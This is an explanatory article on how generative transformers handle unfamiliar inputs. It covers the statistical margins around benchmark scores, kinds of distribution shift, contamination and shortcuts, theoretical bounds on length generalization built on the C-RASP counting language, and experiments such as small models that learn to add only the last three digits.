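# Generative transformers on unseen inputs: benchmark scores, out-of-distribution failures and what interpretability can diagnose

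## What a benchmark score measures and when an input is out of distribution

A generative transformer is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are generative transformers. Developers and customers compare them largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The best models now score near the top of many benchmarks, yet they sometimes fail on questions that look to a person like trivial variations of ones they got right. Researchers do not yet know how often this happens, why it happens, or whether anyone could predict it by examining the inside of a model.

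### How a transformer produces an answer

Before a transformer processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often experiment on, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens to draw information from, and a block that transforms each token's list separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

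In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (billions of internal settings) to make the token that came next more probable. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data: sample conversations, people's preferences between answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nobody specifies the rule the model should use to reach an answer at any stage. Training pushes the model towards the right output on the training examples, regardless of which internal procedure produces it.

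### A score is an estimate

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its score on this sample is 90%, but people usually want to know how well it answers questions like these in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody has written down. If p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions, the standard error (roughly, how much p would vary from one draw to another) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.95 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 1.9 points either way. On the 164 questions in the coding benchmark HumanEval, the same score would have a margin of 4.6 points.

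The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Reading-comprehension benchmarks attach many questions to each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on one such benchmark, DROP. A small lead on a leaderboard may therefore be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for such calculations, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

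*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things a score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions were included.

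All of this assumes that the questions were drawn at random, which benchmark builders seldom do. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. Only 7.0% chose their questions purely by random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The 1.9 points are therefore best read as a minimum, because they cover only chance variation among questions collected from the same source in the same way. Ten thousand more questions of the same sort would shrink the margin, but it still wouldn't apply to questions from any other source.

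### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution is, loosely, a source of data and how often each thing appears in it. An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source, in the same way, as the data used to train or score a model. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when those data did not cover its source or the way it was constructed. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives later.

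Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write a distribution as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where x is an input and y its correct output. A shift can alter p(x), so that different inputs arrive but each keeps its right answer. Rewording a question does this. A shift can also alter p(y|x), so that an unchanged input has a new right answer, as when a tax rule changes and "Which form do I need?" should get a different reply. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers along five axes. For most purposes a coarser division, by what changes, is enough:

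| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer inputs | Length, or number of steps | Training lists had at most 20 items; the new list has 50 |
| New combinations | The arrangement of familiar parts | Training covered red squares and blue circles; the question concerns a red circle |
| Surface form | Wording, spelling, names, numbers or layout, with the same reasoning needed | The trains in a word problem become buses |
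| Subject matter | Topic or field | A model tuned on film reviews has to judge reviews of hearing aids |
| Conditions of use | Users, documents, tools, rules or dates | A tool tested on typed questions receives photographs of handwritten notes |

Real inputs often differ from the training data in several ways at once. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical query that combines an unfamiliar group of patients, a recent guideline and a task format absent from training. A model might handle each of these changes separately but fail when they occur together.

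The usual measure of out-of-distribution failure is the OOD gap, which is accuracy on in-distribution inputs minus accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put single-character typos into 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, a gap of about 16 points. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before answering, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, a gap of about 5. The gap depends on both the model and the particular shift, so it makes little sense to quote one for a model in general. It is also informative only if the two sets of questions are equally hard, because otherwise it mixes the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty. A typo in a crucial word may make a question both less familiar and harder.

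### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Researchers who train a classifier on one labelled dataset can say fairly precisely what lies outside it, but they mostly can't do so for a model trained on much of the internet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) represents the pretraining data as a mixture, P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …, where each P is one source (code, say, or news) and each α is its share. Developers rarely publish the sources or the shares, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model did well on a benchmark because it can answer unfamiliar questions or because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

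Models are trained in several stages, so an input can be out of distribution for one stage but not another. Wang and colleagues define an input as out of distribution with respect to a stage if it is improbable under that stage's data. A coding instruction in an odd format, for example, may be ordinary in the pretraining data but unlike the sample conversations used afterwards. If the model fails on it, the likely fault is in following the instruction, since the model already has the knowledge.

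Full disclosure of the training data would help, but it probably wouldn't settle whether an input is out of distribution, because almost any new sentence is absent from the data word for word yet resembles something in it. *OODBench* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, calls the boundary ill-defined under these conditions. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues for dropping the boundary and treating generalization as a continuous spectrum of how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what its training covered. That seems right as a description, but it is harder to use because a spectrum needs a measure of distance and there is no agreed one.

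A wrong answer to an unusual question does not prove that the model failed because the question was unusual. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that some models may wrongly answer "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because the question is rare in training data. The paper gives this explanation less weight when models miscount the letters in a word, since reasoning models count them correctly, which suggests that some models are just worse at the task.

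Researchers have three main ways around the problem, each with a drawback. One is to train a small model from scratch on data they control. Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. The stories contain essentially no typos, so a misspelt word is out of distribution for that model. In similar experiments on arithmetic, researchers choose which sums go into training. The drawback is that a tiny model may not behave like a large one.

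Another approach is to change the numbers, names, wording or format of a known benchmark question while keeping the reasoning it needs. This works on any model, including those whose training data are secret, because the original question serves as the comparison. The changed question differs from the benchmark, but it may not differ from the training data. The internet is full of spelling mistakes, for example, so the misspelt MMLU questions are out-of-distribution for Llama 3.1 8B only relative to the clean test.

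The remaining option is to write new questions after the developers have finished collecting training data. The training data then can't contain exact copies of the questions, though it may contain similar ones. The new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones.

### Why a score may not carry over

Benchmark scores carry over to unfamiliar inputs to some extent. *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, from the newsletter tairc, cites work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that image models with higher accuracy on familiar images generally had higher accuracy on shifted ones too, with some exceptions. A benchmark can therefore be a decent guide to which of two models is better even when it poorly predicts how well either will do. There are four main reasons why those predictions can be poor.

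The simplest reason a model may score well without the ability being tested is that its training data contained the questions, which researchers call contamination. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) detected 47% of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, on public web pages, so that material is likely, though not certain, to be in training data. In shash42's view, developers do not need the exact questions, because they can now produce training data that resemble a test from a description of it.

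A benchmark may also leave out the conditions in which people use the model. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, an American school mathematics competition also used as an AI benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Success on them would not predict success on similar problems with larger numbers. tairc imagines a university that tests a model on clean English abstracts, after which users give it badly scanned articles, questions half in Spanish and a 70-page report. The original score may have been accurate for the abstracts without showing how well the model handles these other inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the prompt format and the scoring rule are also part of the test distribution, so a model can do well under one scoring rule and badly under another on the same material.

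A benchmark score can also reflect shortcuts, which are cues that give away the answer on the benchmark and nowhere else. Balepur and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question whose options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A test-taker can answer correctly without reading the question by picking the soda can because it is the only drink. Current models can score well above chance on partial information. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark with four options per question, and 67.4% with the passage removed, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

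Shortcuts need not explain all of that success. Some reading questions can be answered from general knowledge, and a model may have memorised some of the passages. A capable test-taker can also work backwards from the options. For example, plates, oil and medicine are hard to recycle, so it can infer that the question is probably about recycling and choose the can. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues on these grounds that success from the options alone is not enough to show that a benchmark or model is flawed, so one has to look at how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore count a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and also fail to reconstruct the question.

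The last reason is that training data can be compatible with several rules that agree on every familiar input but differ elsewhere. Someone who has visited a shop only on weekdays, for example, has evidence that fits "open every day" and "closed on Sundays" equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early case counts determine only that difference, so many pairs of β and D fit them identically but can predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

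When researchers repeat the training, an ordinary shortcut should reappear, while a defect caused by underspecification can appear or disappear with arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. An example of an ordinary shortcut is the skin-cancer classifier mentioned by D'Amour and colleagues, which relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so one would expect every model trained well on those images to use them.

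The clearest demonstration in a transformer came a year earlier, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). They trained 100 copies of BERT, an older transformer that analyses text but does not generate it, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the familiar test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on sentences with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, and the familiar test scores could not have been used to predict which copies would do better.

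It is unclear how far this applies to current models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small generative models and found them highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models from different seeds drift apart during training and then reconverge, while those of smaller models never reconverge. This suggests that the problem may be less severe in larger models. However, agreement about the next token doesn't guarantee agreement on inputs chosen to separate two rules, and repeating a frontier training run 100 times to check would be prohibitively expensive.

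Two models can get the same score by following different rules, so researchers look for the rule inside the model, often with one of three tools. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. In ablation, they disable or neutralise part of the model, such as one attention head, to see which abilities depend on it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

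## What can be proved about generalization to new inputs

The margin of error around a benchmark score applies only to questions from the same source. A guarantee about a different source has to include a measure of how much the two sources differ. The best-known guarantee does this for almost any kind of shift, but because it is so general, it rarely gives a useful number for a large model. Theorists have since proved sharper results by considering only shifts to longer inputs, on tasks with exact rules.

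### A bound that covers any shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers that answer yes or no. Their example is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users (the source) and then has to work for a new user (the target). They proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the fraction of current users' email that the filter misclassifies. The term λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of the same type could achieve. It is large when the source and target need different rules. For example, if the new user wants newsletters that current users mark as spam, no single filter can classify those newsletters correctly for everyone.

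The divergence measures how much the two sources differ, based on how often classifiers of that type disagree with each other. Each pair of classifiers has one disagreement rate on source emails and another on target emails. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs.

Suppose the filter is wrong on 5% of source emails, λ is 0.10, and the worst pair of classifiers disagrees on 1% of source emails but 21% of target emails. The bound is 0.05 + (0.21 − 0.01) + 0.10 = 0.35, so the filter will be wrong on at most 35% of the new user's email.

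The same numbers illustrate the proof. Suppose the best joint classifier is wrong on 4% of source emails and 6% of target emails, so λ is 0.10. Whenever the filter and the joint classifier disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% + 4% = 9% of source emails. On target emails they can disagree on at most 20 points more, or 29%. The filter can only be wrong where it disagrees with the joint classifier or where the joint classifier is wrong, so its error on target emails is at most 29% + 6% = 35%.

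Estimating the divergence requires no labelled target data. One mixes unlabelled emails from the source and target and trains a classifier to tell which of the two each email came from. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the estimated divergence. Estimating λ requires target labels, so in practice people tend to assume it is small.

For large models the bound usually fails to say anything. The more flexible a type of classifier is, the easier it is to find two that agree on nearly all the source data and disagree on much of the target data, which pushes half the divergence towards 1. Estimating the divergence from samples also adds a further term,

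4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. With d = 1,000, a million emails from each side and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.68. It raises the bound in the example from 0.35 to 1.03, and an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. Modern networks have a far larger d than 1,000.

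Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated the most promising bounds in the literature on image-classification tasks with deep networks. Every bound was vacuous, meaning too weak to exclude any error rate, and sampling terms accounted for much of the looseness. Combining the bounds with a newer method of analysis greatly improved the guarantees, but this was still for image classifiers with a known source and target. For a language model with undisclosed training data, outsiders cannot estimate the divergence between source and target, and the model's answers are text rather than yes-or-no labels.

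A vacuous bound is no evidence that a model will fail. It just leaves the question open.

### Longer inputs and counting programs

A model shows length generalization if it answers correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. Theorists study this with tasks of deciding whether a string of symbols belongs to a precisely defined set, so there is a correct answer at every length. Their main tool is C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024.

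At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there, count how many positions so far meet some condition, compare sums and differences of such counts with fixed numbers, and combine the results with "and" and "not". These operations suit transformers because an attention head that gives equal weight to all earlier tokens computes the fraction with some property, which is a count divided by the length.

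Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, illustrate C-RASP with a program that recognises correctly matched brackets nested at most four deep:

1. Count the opening brackets so far, subtract the closing brackets so far, and check that the difference is at least 0.
2. Check that the difference is at most 4.
3. Check that both conditions have held at every position up to this one.
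4. At the end of the string, check that the two counts are equal, and accept the string if steps 3 and 4 both succeed.

For (()()) the difference runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the program accepts. For)( it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The counts match at the end, but the difference dropped below 0 on the way, so the program rejects the string. Five opening brackets in a row take the difference to 5 and also lead to rejection. Nothing in the program refers to the length of the string, so the same four steps work for 10 brackets or 10,000. The program has a depth of two, because step 3 amounts to counting the positions where a condition on counts failed and checking that there are none. (This is unrelated to how deeply the brackets nest.)

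Some simple tasks have no C-RASP program. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, show where this matters when a model checks whether a sequence of actions reaches its goal. In a simple example, each action either adds a red ball to a bag or removes it. If the rules forbid adding a ball that is already there or removing one that isn't, the number of additions minus the number of removals shows whether the ball is in the bag. If the rules allow redundant actions, counts are not enough. "Add, add, remove" leaves the bag empty and "add, remove, add" leaves the ball inside, though both have two additions and one removal. The answer depends on the last action, and theorists call the task of finding that action flip-flop.

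The other standard example is parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It arises in plans when an action's effect depends on the current state, as with a switch that toggles a lamp. Neither flip-flop nor parity has a C-RASP program, even in a version of the language with some information about position. Sarrof and colleagues proved that some planning problems contain flip-flop or parity, but that counting is enough to check plans for any problem whose actions always change what they are supposed to change.

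### What "in the limit" leaves out

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) links C-RASP to learning by analysing an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner receives the correct outputs for every string of length up to n/2. It then picks a transformer that reproduces all of these outputs exactly, can process strings of length up to n, and scores close to the minimum on a measure of complexity. The measure penalises layers, attention heads, numerical precision, large weights and attention between distant positions.

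Huang and colleagues proved that if the task has a C-RASP program, then once n exceeds some length N₀, the selected transformer is right on every string up to length n, even though it was fitted only to strings up to half that length. The argument also works for other ratios. Roughly, this is because a cap on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include a mistake by every wrong one, only right ones remain.

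This guarantee holds only in the limit. The theorem proves that N₀ exists but doesn't give its value, which a practitioner would most want to know. It could be 60 or longer than any text ever written. The learner also gets every string up to a given length instead of a sample, and a two-letter alphabet has about two quadrillion strings of length up to 50. By definition, the learner finds the simplest transformer that fits, whereas real training adjusts weights step by step and may settle on a different one. Huang and colleagues point out that standard starting weights already tend to keep attention between distant positions small, so the complexity measure is not wholly artificial, but this is not a proof about ordinary training.

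The theorem also does not prove that transformers must fail in ordinary training on a task without a C-RASP program. The evidence for such failures comes from experiments by Huang and colleagues, who trained transformers on a range of algorithmic tasks and formal languages. The theory predicted both the successes and the failures.

### How long the training inputs must be

A formula for the missing length would use a cap on the size of the program that describes the task to calculate how long the training strings must be to exclude every wrong program. Chen, Ma and Li found such formulas in 2025 for programs of depth one and for a restricted class of depth-two programs that does not include the bracket program. In March 2026, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no such formula exists for C-RASP in general, even at depth two.

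Their argument begins by showing that a formula for the required length of the training strings would make it possible to decide whether two programs are equivalent. There are only finitely many programs under a given size, and any two that differ do so on some string. The training strings must be long enough to include at least one such string for every differing pair. Anyone who could compute that length could therefore check whether two of these programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to that length. In particular, they could compare a program with one that rejects everything, and so decide whether it accepts any string at all.

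Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues then showed that this would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues rewrite the polynomial equation as a set of smaller equations, each of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z, and represent each variable's value by the number of times a letter occurs. Addition is then easy to check, since the program only compares the total number of x's and y's with the number of z's.

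Multiplication takes more work because C-RASP can add counts but not multiply them, so the string has to contain the product written out in full. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is xx followed by three copies of zzyZZY, which gives two x's, three y's and six z's. The program checks that each block of z's is as long as the opening block of x's, using the capital letters to cancel one block before the next begins. Joining such pieces and checking that every variable has the same value in each gives a depth-two program that accepts only strings that encode a solution. Deciding whether it accepts any string would settle whether the equation has a solution, which is impossible in general. The required length therefore has no formula and grows faster than any function a computer could calculate.

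This result concerns the worst case over all programs of a given size, so many individual tasks may still need only short training strings. But no general procedure can take the size of a task and return a safe training length.

The conclusion changes for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention. These transformers correspond to a fragment of C-RASP that can only count up to a threshold, so they can express "at least three a's" but not "more a's than b's". Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues found a computable bound for this fragment that is exponential in the size of the program, and proved that the exponential is unavoidable. For example, a program that accepts only the string of exactly n a's needs about log₂ n binary digits to write down n. With 20 digits, n can be around a million, and no shorter string distinguishes the program from one that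 rejects everything.

The exponential bound seems more relevant in that real hardware uses fixed precision, but it covers only a narrow fragment. That fragment cannot express even brackets nested one deep, a task on which ordinary transformers do generalize to longer strings. In experiments, length generalization is usually partial, for instance from 50 symbols to 150 or from 40 to 500, and accuracy eventually falls. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest this is partly because the strings needed to identify a perfect solution may be infeasibly long.

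### Which tasks qualify

Even without a safe training length, it would help to know whether a task has a C-RASP program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) gives a procedure for deciding this for regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading from left to right. The procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, an algebraic description of how strings move the machine between states.

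Their leading example is a pair of nearly identical-looking languages. `(ab+bbaa)*` contains the strings made by joining blocks of ab and bbaa in any order, and `(ab+aabb)*` contains those made from ab and aabb. Transformers generalize to longer strings in the bbaa language but not in the aabb language.

The reason involves the running surplus of a's over b's, which returns to 0 at the end of every block. In the aabb language, a surplus of 1 does not determine which symbols can come next. After ababa, a new block has just begun and the next symbol may be a or b. After abaab, an aabb block is about to close and the next symbol must be b. Both strings have three a's and two b's. A program could separate them by counting how often the surplus has reached 2, but in longer strings earlier aabb blocks would also add to that count. At a surplus of 1, the allowed next symbols depend on whether the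 surplus has reached 2 since it was last 0, and tracking this is essentially the flip-flop problem.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues proved that a program can track the machine only if it can tell the states apart using tallies that stay within fixed limits, however long the string. If a block changed a tally, repeating the block would eventually push the tally past any limit, so each block has to leave it unchanged. An aabb block begins and ends with the same steps as an ab block (an a that takes the surplus from 0 to 1, and a b that takes it from 1 to 0) and has two extra steps in between. Since both blocks leave the tally unchanged, the two extra steps must cancel out. The tally is therefore the same before and after the extra steps, and these are the two situations that the program has to distinguish.

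The surplus is also ambiguous in the bbaa language, where it is −1 both after the first b of bbaa and after bba. Only bbaa blocks take the surplus below 0, so a program can distinguish the two positions by counting the times a b has brought the surplus to −1 and subtracting the times the surplus has reached −2. The result is 1 after the first b and 0 after bba, no matter how many blocks came before.

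Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages. For each language, they trained small versions of GPT-2 on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models had to output the machine's state after every symbol. The researchers removed the usual information about position and put a separator between symbols, so that the models could not determine the state from the latest symbol alone. They kept only models that were 100% accurate on new strings of the training lengths. Models of languages in C-RASP stayed almost perfect well beyond 50 symbols, while accuracy on the other languages collapsed, typically soon after 50.

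Every model in that comparison had a perfect in-distribution score, so the score could not predict which ones would fail. The pattern held with ten times as much training data (tested on 100 of the languages) and with training strings of up to 200 symbols from 50 more complicated languages. The main results show the best run for each language, which favors the models, but the averages over five successful runs follow the same trend.

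An earlier study by Li and Cotterell concluded that transformers consistently fail outside a class of languages smaller than C-RASP. Yang, Veseli and colleagues think the results differ partly because that study included only three languages that are in C-RASP but outside the smaller class. It also used a different task, classifying whole strings as valid or invalid. If the choice of task affects results this much, the theory may predict success less reliably than the tests on 125 languages suggest, because those tests all used one format.

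### Longer examples or more of them

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) examines whether a fixed number of training tokens is better divided into many short strings or fewer long ones. The paper covers fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers. It assumes that the learner gets N random strings of length up to K, whereas Huang and colleagues assumed that it gets every string up to some length. The paper then bounds the learner's error on longer strings.

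The proof compares the trained transformer with an ideal one that computes the task correctly. Because precision is fixed, their joint state can change at most some fixed number C of times as they process a string, and it never returns to an earlier state. If the two transformers agree on every string of length up to C, they agree on all strings, since any joint state reached by a longer string is also reached by some string of length up to C.

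A random string of length C will seldom reach the end of the longest chain of changes, because nearly every symbol has to be right. With an alphabet of s letters, each step has at least a 1/s chance of causing a change, so in the worst case only one string in sᶜ reaches the end. The bound on the error is proportional to 1/(N · a), where N is the number of strings, K is their length, and a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. For s = 2 and C = 10, a is 1/1,024 when K = 10 and about 0.59 when K = 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee about 600-fold, and the number of tokens about 300-fold. Making the strings even longer gains little, because a cannot exceed 1.

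Henry and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks, such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. They tested the models on strings five times as long as those in training. Using longer training strings did sharply reduce the number needed, and more complicated tasks required both longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained model mattered less than expected from the theory.

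Developers still cannot use the theorem to choose K. Its constants depend on how many different numbers the hardware can represent, and at normal precision they are so large that Henry and colleagues give only growth rates, not realistic figures for a particular model. Their learner is also unusual. In the main version, it draws weights at random until it finds some that fit the training data. This is a rough stand-in for ordinary training's tendency to find solutions that many weight settings share.

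### Whether written reasoning removes the barriers

Without writing out intermediate steps, a transformer can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers however large the input. With those steps, it can in principle carry out any computation, which is a reason to expect it to get round the limits of counting. But this result establishes only that suitable weights exist. In April 2026, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues asked in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* whether a model could learn such a step-by-step procedure from short examples and apply it correctly to longer ones.

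With a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding position, writing out reasoning steps does not guarantee generalisation to longer inputs on the hardest problems. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can generate the reasoning steps for a problem, the problem is in TC⁰. On a problem outside TC⁰, Huang and colleagues' idealised learner must therefore keep failing at some longer lengths, however long its training examples become. Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles is probably outside TC⁰, though that depends on an unproved conjecture that most specialists accept.

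The trouble comes from two operations that step-by-step work often requires. One is copying text that contains repetitions, where it is easy to lose one's place. The other is looking up the latest value of something that has changed several times, as in the flip-flop task. For copying, Kraus and colleagues propose giving every position its own label, which they call a signpost token. For lookup, they propose recording only changes of value, such as "0 → 1", so that the model can find the current value by counting the changes in each direction. They proved that with both remedies, and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any computer program and generalize to longer runs. The length of the written steps is proportional to the program's running time. The proof relies on C*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP that Sarrof and colleagues developed for inputs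 that contain new object names as well as more symbols.

The output format can matter even for problems inside TC⁰. No C-RASP program can answer parity directly, but one can answer it by writing steps. For the input 1101, the program writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. At each step it only has to compare the number of words written with the number of 1s and alternate between "even" and "odd".

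In Kraus and colleagues' experiments, 25-million-parameter transformers trained on this format at lengths up to 30 solved parity at lengths up to 60, while those trained on a more obvious format did not. On the shuffling task, transformers trained with signposts alone succeeded at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, so they show what the formats make possible more than what a typical run would achieve.

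Kraus and colleagues got similar results by prompting three existing open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with worked examples that had numbered positions. Accuracy generally improved on the shuffling task and on evaluating logical formulas, with larger gains on longer inputs. In a separate test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a piece of code without writing any steps, and they did much better when comments in the code listed each change. A model may therefore fail on a long input in one layout and succeed on the same problem in another, so it is risky to infer from a single failure that the model lacks the ability.

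### Ideal learners and exact tasks

The negative theorems transfer to real models better than the positive ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues assume a learner that receives every example up to a given length and fits them all perfectly. If no safe training length is computable for this ideal learner, none is computable with less thorough training. A proof that the ideal learner succeeds is much weaker evidence about a real model, which learns from a sample by gradual adjustment and may stop at a rule that happens to work on short inputs. However, the negative results concern perfect accuracy at every length, which a developer doesn't need if users never submit more than 200 pages.

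The theorems also apply only to tasks that can be defined exactly in terms of symbols. One can write a C-RASP program for matching brackets but not for summarising a contract or judging whether a review is favourable. Yang, Veseli and colleagues did not test pretrained language models, partly because the results would depend on the prompt format and the training data.

The results on length therefore do not cover paraphrase or new subject matter. A reworded question may be no longer than the original, and counting symbols cannot determine whether the two mean the same thing. C*-RASP comes closest, because it allows for names that never appeared in training, but it treats them as interchangeable labels. To answer questions about an unfamiliar drug or a new tax rule, a model needs information about that drug or rule. Ben-David and colleagues' inequality does apply to such shifts, at least for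 yes-or-no questions, but it is informative only if the divergence and λ are small enough, and nobody has a way to establish that for a large language model.

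## Experiments that control the training data

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly which inputs it was not trained on and how those inputs differ from the training data. They can also change one feature of the training data and see whether the model's failures change. This is most practical with small models and artificial tasks, since training a large model from scratch is very expensive. A common compromise is to control only the last stage of an existing model's training.

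### Addition with a missing digit

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained small generative transformers to add and multiply three-digit numbers. Their addition model had 3 layers, represented each token with 48 numbers and learned from 10,000 sums. They wrote each sum as a bare string of digits and padded each number with zeros to a fixed width. They reversed the answer so that it started with the units digit, because transformers learn that order faster. For example, 349 + 705 = 1,054 became 0034900705450100, which is 00349, then 00705, then 1054 reversed and followed by two zeros.

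The model correctly answered almost 100% of unseen three-digit sums and 0% of longer ones. A larger model trained on 50,000 multiplications showed the same pattern. Accuracy on longer inputs stayed at zero throughout training.

The wrong answers were not random. For 1,349 + 2,705 the model returned 1,054, which is the answer to 349 + 705. For 3,128 × 4,256 the multiplication model returned 32,768, which is 128 × 256. Xu and colleagues checked every pair of numbers below 10,000 and found that the addition model's output always equalled

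(a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000, or in other words the last three digits. The model could write a thousands digit in its answer, as 1,054 shows, but it took no account of one in the question.

This happens because zero-padding put a zero in the thousands place of both inputs in every training example. "Add the two numbers" and "add the last three digits of the two numbers" therefore give identical answers on all the training data, so the training data gave no evidence for the correct rule over the other. The same ambiguity arose in the example of the shop visited only on weekdays. The data did not force the model to ignore the thousands digit either. An unfamiliar digit there could have scrambled the output, but Xu and colleagues found that changing it left the model's probabilities for each digit of the answer largely the same.

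Two variations suggest that length itself was not the problem. Every training number had a 0 in the units place in the first variation and in the tens place in the second. Both models again scored 100% on familiar sums and 0% on unfamiliar ones, and each ignored the digit that had never varied. Under the rule Xu and colleagues found, the second model treats 349 + 705 as 309 + 705 and answers 1,014, even though the question is no longer than the ones it trained on. The result was the same with more data, with somewhat larger models, and with answers written in the normal order, although that order made training about seven times slower.

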